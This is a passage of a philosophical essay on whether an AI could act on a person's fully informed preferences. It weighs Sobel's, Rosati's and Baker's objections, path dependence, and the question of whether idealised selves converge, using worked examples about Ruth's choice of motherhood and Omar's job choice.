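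In *Knowledge and collective preferences*, Sturgis (2003) compared the statistical method's estimates for participants in a deliberative poll with the opinions they reached by deliberating. The results were broadly similar, which makes it less likely that the estimates merely reflect what kind of people follow politics. Both methods implied that political awareness had a strong effect on individuals but usually only a modest effect on collective opinion, because individual changes cancelled out. Collective opinion still shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues. However, an AI acting for one person needs to be right about that person, and a method could predict a group's average opinion quite well while being wrong about many of its members.

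### What patients choose

Medical decisions are closer to Ruth's, because they concern the patient's own life. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that explain a patient's options, with their benefits and harms, and help the patient work out what matters most to them. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* combines 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and covers research up to March 2022. The trials compared people given an aid with people given usual care, which might be a general leaflet or nothing.

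With the aids, people scored an average of about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 1.75 times as likely to choose an option that matched their own informed values, although only 21 of the trials measured this and Cochrane has moderate confidence in the result.

The match can improve while patients as a group make much the same choices. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* combines 58 trials with 14,981 adults considering non-urgent surgery. Those who received decision support knew more about their condition and treatment, but they were about as likely as the others to choose the more invasive treatment (ratio 0.97, margin of error 0.90 to 1.04). The effect varied with the type of surgery. The similar overall rates could mean that information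 changed few people's minds, or that it changed many minds in both directions. If 60 out of 100 patients would have chosen surgery without support, and support led ten of them to refuse it and ten others to accept it, the total would still be 60.

A randomised trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because it shows what each patient chose with the aid or without it, but not both. The trials show how likely a patient is to benefit from better information, but not which patients chose differently because of it. A deliberative poll does record what the same person thought before and after, though it doesn't show how much of an individual's change came from the facts.

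The measure of success in these trials also limits what we can learn from them. According to *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*, researchers in the field have agreed that a choice is good if it matches what the informed patient finds most important. Someone who cares most about avoiding pain and chooses the less painful treatment has chosen well by this standard. It tests whether patients found the right means to what they value, but not whether they would value different things if they knew more, which is what Ruth would need to know about motherhood.

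Cochrane found no clear difference in patients' regret about their decisions. We might have expected less regret if the aids had corrected many serious mistakes, but people often regret a decision because it turned out badly, even when they chose well. And a patient who never learned about a better treatment may feel no regret, just as Fred would have been content with a convincing piece of glass.

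## Could any mind know everything relevant and still choose?

Decision aids include only facts that somebody already knows and a patient can take in. Railton's standard requires far more information. To apply it to Ruth, we would need to know what she would want for herself if she fully grasped what it would be like to live with a child and to live without one. Several philosophers have argued that no mind could have this much information and still reach a verdict.

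The reason no mind could do this matters. If human brains are just too small, the standard could still be a useful ideal, much as engineers calculate with frictionless surfaces that nobody can make. But the description of a fully informed person might also contradict itself. On David Lewis's widely used theory of conditionals, any claim about what would happen under an impossible condition is trivially true. Both "if Ruth were fully informed, she would want a child" and "if Ruth were fully informed, she would want not to have one" would then be true, so an AI trying to act on her fully informed preference couldn't tell which choice to follow.

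### Living every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. This is the same Sobel who later defended informed desires against Enoch. His argument, which crazy88 and the co-author summarise, is about how a judge could ever get the information. In steps, it goes roughly as follows:

1. What is good for a person depends on how they would rank the lives open to them if they had full information about each.
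2. Nobody can properly judge some of those lives without living them.
3. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
4. So a judge who lives the lives in series, remembering each one, will not experience the later lives as the real person would.
5. A judge who forgets each life before starting the next avoids this problem, but has to get the memories back in order to compare the lives.
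6. Suddenly recalling a life from a very different point of view may be so unlike living it that the judge can't assess it properly.
7. So neither method gives the judge a fair comparison.

Suppose Ruth first lives fifty years with a daughter and then fifty years without one. In the second life she would miss a daughter who never existed in that life, and the free evenings that a childless Ruth would enjoy might seem empty to her. If she lived them in the opposite order, she would remember during the first year of motherhood how well she used to sleep. Baker mentions in a note the related worry that someone who already knew everything couldn't know what it is like to be surprised, and so would not be fully informed.

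Amnesia would let Ruth live each life as if it were her only one, but the trouble starts when her memories return. Even twenty yes-or-no choices would give her 2²⁰ possible lives, or about a million. Living them at fifty years each would take about 52 million years. If one of the choices was whether to have a child, she would then remember raising about half a million children. While she was living with her daughter, hardly anything mattered to her more. It is hard to guess how much that daughter would matter to someone who remembered all the others.

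Sobel adds that the process might drive the judge mad. crazy88 and the co-author point out that stipulating a sane judge may not help, because any judge similar enough to Ruth to speak for her good might go mad, and requiring sanity would then rule out every suitable candidate. One commenter on their post objects that this treats the judge too much like a human being. That is fair if the judge is software with an enormous memory, but the theory needed a version of Ruth. The insanity objection is a guess about psychology and doesn't show a contradiction, but it does suggest that Ruth might have to change so much to stay sane that we would doubt she was still Ruth.

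The argument also requires a very high standard of accuracy. We accept that people who have had two jobs can usually say which was better for them, even though they remember both imperfectly and may be looking back from a third. A philosopher who defines Ruth's good as the judge's verdict can't accept such imperfect memories, but an AI that treats the verdict only as evidence could accept a judge with slightly distorted ones.

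### What only experience can teach

Much depends on the second step, that nobody can properly judge some lives without living them. This is clearly false of many lives. Ruth doesn't have to spend thirty years in constant pain to know that it would be a bad way to live. The step is more plausible for lives unlike anything she has experienced, which may include motherhood.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some experiences transformative. They can teach a person something they could not have learned any other way, and they can change what the person cares about most. Becoming a parent often does both. Paul focuses mainly on people who have yet to decide. We would like to make big decisions by imagining what each option would be like and choosing the one we prefer, but Ruth can't do this if she has no way to imagine being a mother.

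The two kinds of change also help explain why Sobel's judge is in difficulty. Motherhood teaches something new, so the judge has to live it. Doing so solves Ruth's problem of imagination, but it also changes what the judge cares about, and the judge is then no longer neutral.

Ruth could get some of the missing information by asking her friends what having children was like, or by looking at surveys of how satisfied parents are. People rely on this kind of evidence when choosing restaurants and cancer treatments, and there is no obvious reason to ignore it here. If nearly all the women who resemble her in temperament and circumstances say they are glad they had children, she has learned something, even if she can't imagine what they feel. But those women are judging by the values they have as mothers. Ruth can infer from the survey that she would probably come to share those values, but not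 how much weight she should give them before she does.

In his comments under crazy88's post, Yudkowsky doubts that living a life makes someone a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think it was an excellent idea. He doesn't want an AI to count the strength of that craving as a reason to give him heroin, even though only an addict knows what the craving is like. He thinks the AI should evaluate the experiences he would have by his present values, including his present feelings about acquiring and satisfying new desires.

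This works well for heroin, but Ruth's love for a future daughter is harder to classify. If it is like the craving, it is just a strong desire that motherhood would produce, and her having it later doesn't show that she should want a child now. If it is more like finally understanding a piece of music, then a judge who never felt it would be missing something worth knowing about the daughter. Most parents would presumably choose the second description. It isn't clear what further information would settle which is right, because the mother and the childless woman could agree about every fact, including what the mother feels, and still disagree. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his suggestion mostly moves Sobel's difficulty into the problem of modelling how a person cares about their future selves without simply adopting those selves' desires.

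### Sobel's second thoughts

Sobel reprinted the article with a postscript in his 2016 collection, *From Valuing to Value*. According to Bramble's review of the collection, Sobel is no longer sure that a subjectivist has to fit so much experience into one mind, and he suggests two ways to avoid doing so.

One is to compare possible futures two at a time. To help Ruth, a judge might need to know only a likely life with a child and a likely life without one. This removes the 52 million years and probably the madness too. Not every pair has to be compared, which matters because about 1.05 million lives make about 550 billion pairs. But the judge must still have lived both lives or understand both without living them, so the bias in step 3 can arise with only two lives. The results may also be inconsistent. Suppose one judge prefers having a child to moving abroad, a second prefers moving abroad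 to Ruth staying in her job, and a third prefers her staying in her job to having a child. Each judge knows the two lives perfectly well, yet together their preferences run in a circle like Francene's.

Sobel's other suggestion is to score each life, without comparing it to others, by how far the person's preferences are satisfied within it. Sobel calls theories of this sort "isolatable". If Ruth would score 74 per cent as a mother and 70 per cent without children, motherhood would be slightly better for her, and no mind would need to know both lives from the inside.

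Bramble finds neither suggestion convincing. He regards the original argument as the most serious objection to subjectivism in thirty years, and doubts that anyone could build a reasonably detailed ranking from pairwise comparisons. He also asks how Ruth's preferences about her actual life could have any authority if she knew little about the lives she might have had instead. For example, someone who has never wanted much could score 95 per cent because there was little to satisfy. The percentages are also hard to compare, since the mother and the childless woman want different things and 74 per cent of one set might be worth less than 70 per cent of the other. An isolatable theory does not need the impossible judge, because it gives up most of the information the judge was supposed to have.

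This is in some tension with Sobel's answer to Enoch. King (2019), in another review of *From Valuing to Value*, finds it a little frustrating that Sobel is pessimistic early in the book about whether anyone can specify full information adequately, but later argues that it is well motivated. An idealisation can have a sensible purpose and still be impossible to carry out. Sobel wanted people to respond to options as they really are, and they can mostly do that if they know a good deal about the options without knowing everything.

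### A judge without a character

Rosati's argument would apply even to a judge with perfect memory and unlimited time. Norlin (1995), in a review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains it with two flavours of ice cream, licorice and peach. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't give anyone different tastes from the ones they would have had after eating peach. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because the person is also choosing whether to develop certain sensitivities or stifle them. The argument then runs:

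1. To compare the two lives properly, the judge must fully appreciate both.
2. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they have the right character for it.
3. The two characters are opposed, so nobody can have both at once.
4. So the judge must be able to take on either character without being tied to one of them.
5. But to prefer one life to the other, the judge needs a character of their own.
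6. So a judge who can fully appreciate both lives has no standpoint from which to prefer either.

Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows how theorists come to give the judge such a changeable character. They start with facts and experiences, add education because some tastes take training, and then find that character can also keep the judge from appreciating something. Noggle says he might be too impatient to appreciate being a parent, but might enjoy it immensely if he overcame his impatience. If Ruth is impatient in the same way, it seems unfair to let her impatience decide the matter, just as it would be to let a false belief about her maternity leave decide it.

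A belief is correct if it is true, but traits of character have no comparable standard of correctness. Noggle imagines becoming more spiritual and wanting a life of meditation, or becoming more worldly and wanting a business degree, and he has no standard comparable to truth for deciding which change would be a correction. A theorist who doesn't want to assume a view of the good life therefore has to let the judge consider every option from the standpoint of every character the person could have. Noggle thinks the mistake was to model desire on belief. What is true for one person is true for everyone, so the best conditions for finding the truth may well exclude whatever is peculiar to one person's point of view. But what makes Ruth's life go well can be peculiar to Ruth, so a method that excludes her point of view may also exclude what is good for her.

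Defenders can reply that the judge was only ever a metaphor for a collection of preferences, an interpretation Noggle considers. The collection includes the preferences Ruth would have with one character, those she would have with another, and so on, and the strongest preferences win. No single mind has to combine them, so Rosati's contradiction never arises. But this requires a way to compare the preferences' strength, and it is unclear what it would mean for the patient Ruth to long for a child exactly as much as the impatient Ruth longs for her freedom when no one person has felt both. Noggle also objects that these desires belong to imaginary people quite different from Ruth, which raises the separate question of why she should care about them.

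Norlin thinks Rosati can show only that anyone who tries to picture such a judge runs into awkward puzzles, not that the judge is impossible. This seems right, and the doubtful steps are probably the second and third. A good novelist can write an obtuse character from the inside without becoming obtuse. People also compare experiences that they can't have at the same time, as when someone who was painfully shy at fifteen and is outgoing at forty says which has been better.

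Rosati could answer that the forty-year-old is judging as an outgoing person, and that the shy teenager might have found the parties of later life exhausting. That worry is reasonable, but in raising it she would concede that there can be a judge. Someone who has been both shy and outgoing, and ends up as one of them, can still prefer something. But that judge is no longer neutral, and neutrality was what made the judge's verdict seem better than Ruth's own.

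Perhaps some characters are better placed to judge. John Stuart Mill held that a person who has known both the pleasures of a pig and those of Socrates can say which are better, and a sympathetic person may understand obtuseness better than an obtuse person understands sympathy. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information theories partly because the changes they require in a person's motives are beneficial. He adds that the theory can count a person's ideals among those motives, so someone who already wants to be more patient has their own reason to listen to a more patient self. This deals with cases where the change has a clear direction, but Ruth's two lives don't seem to be such a case. A mother may understand things that a childless woman doesn't, but decades of independence could also teach Ruth things she would never learn as a mother,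 and neither kind of understanding includes the other.

Noggle's own solution distinguishes the central concerns that make someone who they are from their more peripheral ones. A judge who kept Ruth's central concerns would have a character on which to base a choice. But this judge couldn't fully appreciate a life that required different central concerns, so we would have to give up the first step and accept that the judge sees some lives only from the outside.

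Norlin sets a more modest standard, on which Ruth knows only what she is capable of knowing. This standard escapes Rosati's argument because the judge never has to take on a character that she couldn't have. Murphy prefers to do without hypothetical desires, but also allows that a theory with a more modest information requirement might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's objections.

### Knowing what you will do

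Baker's argument doesn't depend on what experience can teach or how it changes people. His target is Smith's theory, on which an omniscient and perfectly rational version of a person determines what they have reason to do. Baker starts from the thought that there is no point in deliberating about something you already know you will do:

1. If a perfectly rational agent knows that they will do something, they can't deliberate about whether to do it.
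2. For any perfectly rational agent, there is some possible action that they can deliberate about.
3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible action, whether they will do it.
4. So no agent can be both perfectly rational and omniscient.

The first step is too strong as it stands. If Ruth decides on Monday to visit her sister on Saturday, she then knows what she will do on Saturday, but this knowledge comes from her deliberation and doesn't make it pointless. Baker calls such knowledge deliberative. Knowledge of one's own future actions is non-deliberative if it comes from anywhere else, such as a brain scan, an oracle or past experience. Even that may leave room for deliberation. Baker knows that he won't finish a paper unless he has a deadline, but he can still think about whether to finish it, in case this turns out to be the time he shows some backbone. So he replaces two of the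 steps with narrower ones about certainty:

- Someone who is non-deliberatively certain that they will do something can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
- An omniscient agent is non-deliberatively certain, for every possible action, whether they will do it.

Two arguments that an omniscient agent must be certain lead to the same conclusion when combined with the second step. First, the agent knows that it is omniscient, and therefore that any evidence against its beliefs is misleading. Second, it has to know very long lists of truths. If it gave each of a thousand independent truths a probability of 0.999, it would give the whole list a probability of only about 0.37, which is much too low to count as knowledge.

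A critic might say that this confuses what will happen with what has to happen. Ruth is sure that she will eat breakfast tomorrow, but she could still skip it. Baker accepts that this is a fallacy for ordinary people and tries to prove that it isn't one for an omniscient agent. Let *p* be the claim that the agent will perform some intentional action:

1. If *p* is true, the agent is certain of *p*, and certain that the action depends on deciding to do it.
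2. The agent can't get rid of these certainties by choosing to, because no evidence could rationally change them and the agent didn't form them by making a decision.
3. A perfectly rational agent can't decide to do something else while holding them.
4. So if *p* is true, deciding otherwise is not in the agent's power.
5. The alternatives could then come about only by luck, and since *p* is true, luck doesn't bring them about either.
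6. So if *p* is true, nothing the agent can do from that time on would make it false.

In Baker's notation the conclusion is

$$p \rightarrow \Box_0\, p$$

where the box means that something is true in every future the agent has the power to bring about. The omniscient agent is right to think like a fatalist, whatever the rest of us should think.

The philosopher David Faraci suggested to Baker that the agent might foresee its own deliberation and then carry it out, so that its knowledge would be based on deliberation. Baker replies that the agent would still have overwhelming other evidence, including the laws of nature and the state of its own mind, so it would never need to deliberate to know what it would do.

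Others have proposed that the agent could set aside its knowledge of its own actions while it thinks, as a teacher marking essays ignores the students' taste in music. Baker answers that the teacher ignores it because it is irrelevant to the marks. Smith can't say the same of the agent's future actions, since on his theory nothing counts as relevant until the agent has decided. Baker compares this to archery, where aiming into the wind makes sense if the target is already in place, but not if the bull's-eye is wherever a perfectly straight shot would land.

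We could also settle for an agent who is almost perfect. Baker thinks there are at least three candidates. One doesn't know its own future actions, another can't deliberate, and a third deliberates despite what it knows, with some double-mindedness. They might give different advice, and he sees no clear way to rank their different failings. The first candidate looks adequate for advising Ruth, though, because it could still know everything about motherhood, and she doesn't need it to know in advance what it will advise.

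Baker is arguing against attempts to explain all practical reasons by what an ideal agent would choose. He explicitly leaves open whether his argument also refutes theories of a person's own good, such as Railton's, though he suspects that a version of it is a problem for some of them and not for others. He also notes that a narrower theory might justify setting some information aside by appealing to reasons it doesn't have to explain.

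Informed preferences might also avoid the objection, because they don't obviously require deliberation. Ruth can prefer peach ice cream to licorice without deliberating, and an omniscient Ruth could presumably still prefer one life to another even if she always knew which she would prefer. Baker allows that a theory based on desires that would survive full information might avoid his objection, so long as it doesn't treat deliberation as part of being rational. He warns that such a theory would have trouble explaining why information improves desires rather than just changing them.

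One version of the problem remains for an AI. Suppose the AI will do whatever the informed Ruth says. If she knows the actual Ruth's whole future, she knows whether Ruth will have a child, and so she knows her own verdict before she has compared the lives. The remedy is to tell her only what would follow if Ruth had a child and what would follow if she didn't. She needs nothing more to compare the lives, and ordinary advisors work with the same kind of conditional facts.

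### If the AI knows and only predicts

An AI could hold all the information in the person's place and predict what the person would say if informed. This removes many of the practical obstacles, since the AI doesn't get bored or miss a daughter from another life. Baker's argument also doesn't rule out the AI knowing the verdict in advance, because predicting someone's choice isn't the same as deliberating about it.

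If *enhancement* describes an impossible mind, no amount of computing power will reveal what that mind would want, just as nobody can work out the area of a round square. If it describes a mind that is merely very hard to produce, a powerful AI might be able to predict what that mind would want without producing it. Sobel's arguments seem to be mostly about difficulty, at least when the judge has to consider only a few lives. Rosati's argument comes closer to showing a contradiction, but only if the judge must have no leanings at all. So an AI could try to predict what Ruth would say after living two lives, provided it also specified how she would remember them and what character she would have at the end. Its answer would be about the person it had specified, and a different specification might give a different answer.

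crazy88 and the co-author suggest a version that never puts two lives in one mind. The AI would simulate many versions of Ruth, developing along different paths, and let some of them vote and bargain over what to do. This idea comes from a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nobody in this parliament needs amnesia, because each member lives only one life. For the same reason, no member can compare their own life with all the others, so the mother might overrate motherhood and the childless woman might underrate it. The selection of members matters as well. If most of the lives open to a person would drive them insane, choosing members at random could produce a vote by the mad. And the method needs some way to combine views that conflict, which is the subject of another of Sobel's objections.

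The simulations might also be a moral problem. To predict how Ruth would feel after thirty years with a daughter, an AI might have to model her in such detail that the model had feelings too. Yudkowsky therefore wants the AI to use models abstract enough not to create a person. He admits he doesn't know how a system could assess conscious experiences accurately without having any.

*Substitution* avoids most of this, because it keeps Ruth's present final preferences and changes only her picture of the world. Yudkowsky describes a system with consistent values looking over the lives a person might lead. The system forgets nothing, so it doesn't need amnesia, and it never has to take on the character of the person living each life. Baker makes a similar point about agents who are rational merely because they choose effective means to their ends. A theory that used such agents could explain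 what people have reason to do by their desires and the truth, and the omniscient agent would be "an idle embellishment".

Transformative experiences are the hard case for substitution. The AI may know that Ruth would adore a daughter and would stop caring about her free evenings, but it has to use her present preferences to judge how good that would be. Those preferences fairly clearly favor having a daughter if she wants a life that she will find deeply fulfilling, whatever it contains, but count against it if she wants to remain the independent person she is now. If she has never thought about whether she would welcome such a change, her present preferences may not settle the question, and the AI would have to ask her or supply a value of its own.

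*Telling* Ruth the facts doesn't produce an impossible mind, because Ruth herself chooses. Sobel's argument barely affects this approach, although hearing about one life first might influence how she hears about the other. Rosati's doesn't apply as long as the conversation doesn't change her character. Paul's point affects it most, because Ruth can believe the AI when it tells her that mothers love their children more than they expected to, and still not know what that love is like. She would be choosing with less than full information, as everyone who has had a child has done.

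Baker's argument could become relevant to telling Ruth what the AI knows if the AI included a forecast of her decision. If she were told that she was almost certain to have a child, she might stop weighing the reasons, or might choose the opposite to prove the AI wrong. The AI could leave out the forecast and still tell her everything it could about what either life would be like.

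## Would every route to full information lead to the same preferences?

If a mind could know everything relevant to a choice and still prefer one option, an AI could act on a person's fully informed preference, provided the person has only one. They would have several if their preferences were path dependent, meaning that what they end up wanting depends on the order in which they learn things or have experiences.

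Beliefs don't have to be path dependent. If Fred gets two independent tips about the diamond, Bayes' rule multiplies his odds by a number for each tip, so their order doesn't matter. But the order of someone's experiences may affect their preferences. Someone who builds a career and then takes a long break may come to value work differently from someone who takes the break first.

### Two experiences in two orders

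Imagine that Omar cares about achievement and comfort. His weight on achievement can range from 0 (he cares only about comfort) to 1 (he cares only about achievement), and it starts at 0.5. He can take a demanding job or an easy one, and he will take the demanding one if his weight ends up above 0.5.

To be fully informed, Omar has to know what both a great success and a long stretch of ease are like. Each experience makes him care more about what it offered. Whichever he has first closes 60 per cent of the gap between the weight he currently gives it and the maximum. The second closes only 30 per cent of its gap, because by then his preferences are harder to change.

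| Order | After the first experience | After the second | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement, then comfort | 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Demanding |
| Comfort, then achievement | 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44 | Easy |

Omar has had the same two experiences either way, but he makes opposite choices.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions. The experiences have to change what Omar wants for its own sake, not just his beliefs about the jobs. The first also has to affect him much more than the second. If the second closed 37.5 per cent of the gap, he would end up at 0.5 in either order, as he would if his weight were a running average that counted both experiences equally. If the second closed more than that, the later experience would have more influence on his final weight, and starting with achievement would lead him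 to the easy job.

The order changes Omar's final weight by 0.12 wherever he starts, but it changes his choice only if his starting weight is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Someone who started at 0.8 would take the demanding job in either order.

Omar might also never settle. If he kept recalling the two experiences in turn, and each recollection closed 30 per cent of the gap, his weight would eventually alternate between about 0.59 and 0.41, and he would change his mind about the job every time. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a forum comment from 2013, suggests that a person reasoning about morality might likewise have several final positions, depending on the order in which they consider arguments, or might have none and keep moving between positions forever.

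A fully informed Omar would know that the order had affected him, and might try to correct for it. But if he ended up at 0.56, he could say that his early success had shown him what mattered, and at 0.44 he could say the same about his early rest. A process that changes someone's values can easily leave them glad of the change, so their approval afterwards is weak evidence that the process was good. He could average the two results, but that would put him back at 0.5, with no preference between the jobs.

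Imagining an Omar who gets all the information at once doesn't avoid the problem, because many possible minds would know everything about both jobs, and they wouldn't all prefer the same one. Choosing the mind most like Omar doesn't help here, because 0.56 and 0.44 are equally far from where he started.

### Too many voices

Sobel's 1994 article raised a related objection, which crazy88 and the co-author call "too many voices". People's outlooks change during their lives, so what they would want if fully informed probably changes too. If we gave full information to Ruth at 20, 36 and 60, we might get three different opinions about whether she should have a child.

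We could consult only one of them, but crazy88 and the co-author think any particular choice would be ad hoc. We could combine their opinions, but then we would need to know how to weigh a strong preference at 20 against a mild one at 60. Economists have the same difficulty when they compare different people's well-being, because two people's numbers may not be on the same scale. Or we could claim that all the informed Ruths would agree, but we would need an argument for that.

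Choosing today's Ruth seems less arbitrary than choosing one of the others, since she is the one making the decision. But Ruth at 60 will have to live with the result, and she may think she cared too much about her free evenings at 36. Even if we settle on today's Ruth, she could reach different preferences by different routes.

### What the facts leave open

Ruth can't work out from what she knows now how much to value independence for its own sake, and if Hume was right that full information is compatible with any end, she couldn't work it out by learning more either. More facts might still *cause* her to value it more or less, as Omar's experiences did, but the facts wouldn't show which change was an improvement.

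So full information may be too weak a constraint to pick out one set of preferences. It rules out preferences that rest on factual mistakes, but someone with no factual mistakes left can still be torn between several things. We could add requirements, such as that Ruth be calm or imagine each option vividly, but we would have to justify them. It is also unclear how she should resolve conflicts between her general principles and her intuitions. Scientists have some reason to prefer simple theories if the truth is often simple. But if there is no independent truth about what Ruth should value, she needs another reason to prefer simple principles to a complicated set of intuitions.

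In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call choices like these "free parameters", including which arguments a person finds persuasive and how far the person is willing to move from their starting point. They argue that if there are no objective moral truths, resolving inconsistencies and factual disagreements is "greatly underpowered" to make people converge. It would be odd to doubt that there are any objective truths about value but still believe that there is one correct way to idealise a person.

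### Would ideal reasoners agree?

Michael Smith is more optimistic and claims that all fully rational people would have the same desires. Sobel (1999) examines this claim in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* If Smith is right, all of Ruth's fully informed and rational selves would agree too, however they became informed.

Smith's view allows people to like different ice creams, because he treats a person's tastes as part of their circumstances. Someone who prefers beer can agree that if they preferred wine, they would have a reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel thinks this deals well with tastes, but not with what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. But he opposes cruelty, and wants not to be cruel even if he came to desire it.

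Ideals don't have to be moral. Some people want to keep dressing fashionably even if they later stop caring about fashion, but don't think everyone else should. For Smith to be right, all rational people would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and have all the same ideals, including personal ones like this.

Ruth's love of independence could be a taste or an ideal. If it is a taste, she can happily accept that she would want something else as a mother. If it is an ideal, she wants to stay independent even if motherhood would make her stop caring about it, so she really does disagree with the mother she might become.

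The answer also depends on how specific the agreement has to be. Two people may both want to listen to music while only one wants to hear a particular Rolling Stones album very loud. All the informed versions of Ruth presumably want her to have a good life, but an AI can't infer from this whether she should have a child.

Smith's main evidence is that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that people have settled disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel replies that much of this agreement had other causes. The arguments often contained mistakes or relied on religious authority, and they often worked on people who already shared a moral vocabulary or weren't in a position to object. Smith would need examples of radically different cultures coming to agree because of accurate facts and good reasoning.

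Smith also thinks that nobody has any reason to act unless rational people's desires converge. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, since it would mean that a disagreement among ideal reasoners could leave him with no reason to avoid pain. If Sobel is right, Ruth's informed preferences can give her reasons even if nobody else would share them.

People already agree about the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but the Forethought essay points out that these are useful for almost any goal. Once people have plenty of them, they may want very different things. The essay compares moral reflection to walking. People who start in the same place and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. A superintelligent AI could run billions of reflections for each person, each simulating millions of years of thought. This would remove many factual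 errors, but it would also give people's views much more room to diverge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether different people would agree closely enough to make nearly the best use of the whole future. An AI advising Ruth needs much less agreement. Her informed selves only have to agree about the decision in front of her. They also share a childhood and a temperament, but that doesn't guarantee that they will end up with the same preferences.

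### Simulated reflection

Researchers have tested some of this with computer models of reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's general principles and particular judgements fit together. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023), a program starts with a set of judgements and alternately adjusts its principles and its judgements. It scores each combination by how well the judgements fit the principles (55 per cent of the score), how systematic the principles are (35 per cent), and how close the judgements are to the original ones (10 per cent).

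One example starts with three judgements:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five.

The program adopts the principle that someone must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. It keeps the first and third judgements and gives up the second. It could have resolved the conflict in other ways, such as by choosing a different principle. The relative importance of the three scores is also a free parameter.

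Sometimes two adjustments score equally well and the program picks one at random, so a single starting point can lead to different results. Freivogel ran the program on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two starting points for each, to see whether reflection brings different starting points together. The process increased agreement but didn't always lead to a unique result.

Omar's model behaves similarly. Two people who start at 0.3 and 0.7 end up only about 0.11 apart if they have the same experiences in the same order. Having those experiences in different orders can widen that gap to 0.23 or almost close it.

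Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model, in which every individual was certain to reach an equilibrium. They found it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. The two results are compatible, because people's views can become more similar without becoming the same. But both models are about making a person's views fit together, and we can learn little from them about how thirty years of motherhood would change Ruth's values.

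### How much agreement is enough?

Longer reflection might remove the differences, but if there is no fact about what Ruth should value, it is hard to see what would lead her informed selves to agree. With beliefs, enough evidence often leads people who started with different opinions to the same conclusion, because there is a fact that the evidence supports. We would also have to decide which kind of reflection to extend, since different kinds might lead to different preferences.

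It is more reasonable to hope that most informed Ruths would agree about many things. Out of 1,000, perhaps 990 would want her to check her employment contract, and probably none would want her to spend her life eating bricks. If they split 520 to 480 over having a child, an AI could still rely on them about the contract, so an idealisation can be useful without giving one answer to every question.

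Some vagueness may also be acceptable. A commenter under *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of Sobel's 1994 article, compares well-being to baldness. A good definition of "bald" shouldn't draw a sharp line between two heads with almost the same amount of hair. Similarly, if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable.

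This is different from a tie. If having a child and not having one were exactly equally good for Ruth, adding £100 to one option should make it the better choice. But the £100 probably wouldn't change any informed Ruth's mind. An AI that treated the options as tied might let a trivial advantage decide whether she has a child.

The commenter's suggestion seems right about some decisions, and a theory of well-being can probably accommodate it. It helps Ruth less, because her informed selves are most likely to disagree about the big decisions she wanted their advice on.

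### Spread and muddle

Yudkowsky expected some of people's wishes to be unclear even after extrapolation, and he described two measures of this. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. For example, someone might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. *Muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict each other. Someone is muddled if they wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't get one. Fred is also muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, but would be indignant to find box A empty.

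A person's wish to be better can increase or reduce the spread of preferences they might end up with. If they haven't decided what kind of person to become, that choice could affect millions of their later decisions. But someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If there is too much spread and muddle, an AI at an early stage of development should leave the problem pending and call a programmer rather than guess, or else suspend itself or shut down safely.

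Yudkowsky would let uncertain wishes forbid things more easily than require them, as he would with distant ones. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this is a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He soon came to doubt that detailed rules about influence belonged in the AI's starting design, partly because they might make it too hard for people to agree on something better.

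Path dependence doesn't fit neatly into the definition of spread. An AI might predict with certainty that Omar would end up at 0.56 by one route and 0.44 by the other. To calculate a spread, it would still have to decide how likely each route is, or how much each should count. If Omar would have his success first in 90 per cent of his likely futures, the spread might look small. But his success could come first just because employers in his town are hiring, which seems a poor reason to say that he really prefers achievement.

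Waiting makes sense when the person loses little by it. Omar might be able to wait a year before choosing a job. Ruth is 36, and if the AI waits long enough for her preferences to become clear, she may no longer be able to have a child. It could help her keep the option open for longer, perhaps through egg freezing, but at some point waiting amounts to choosing not to have a child.

### A parliament of selves

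The parliament of simulated selves that crazy88 and the co-author propose gives the AI a way to act when a person's informed selves disagree. Its members can come from different times in the person's life as well as from different paths. The parliament answers the "too many voices" objection in practice, because the AI no longer has to choose one voice or assume that they all agree. In his comment, Yudkowsky says a parliament is attractive because it sounds like something a computer could carry out. He doesn't suggest that it is a plausible account of what makes things valuable.

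Trading helps most when the members care about different things. If some informed Omars care mainly about having an impressive job and others mainly about living by the sea, they can agree on an impressive job by the sea. In a much larger example from Forethought, people with common-sense values get the Milky Way, utilitarians get all the other galaxies, and both groups are nearly satisfied. It is harder to compromise on whether Ruth should have a child, because there is no middle option.

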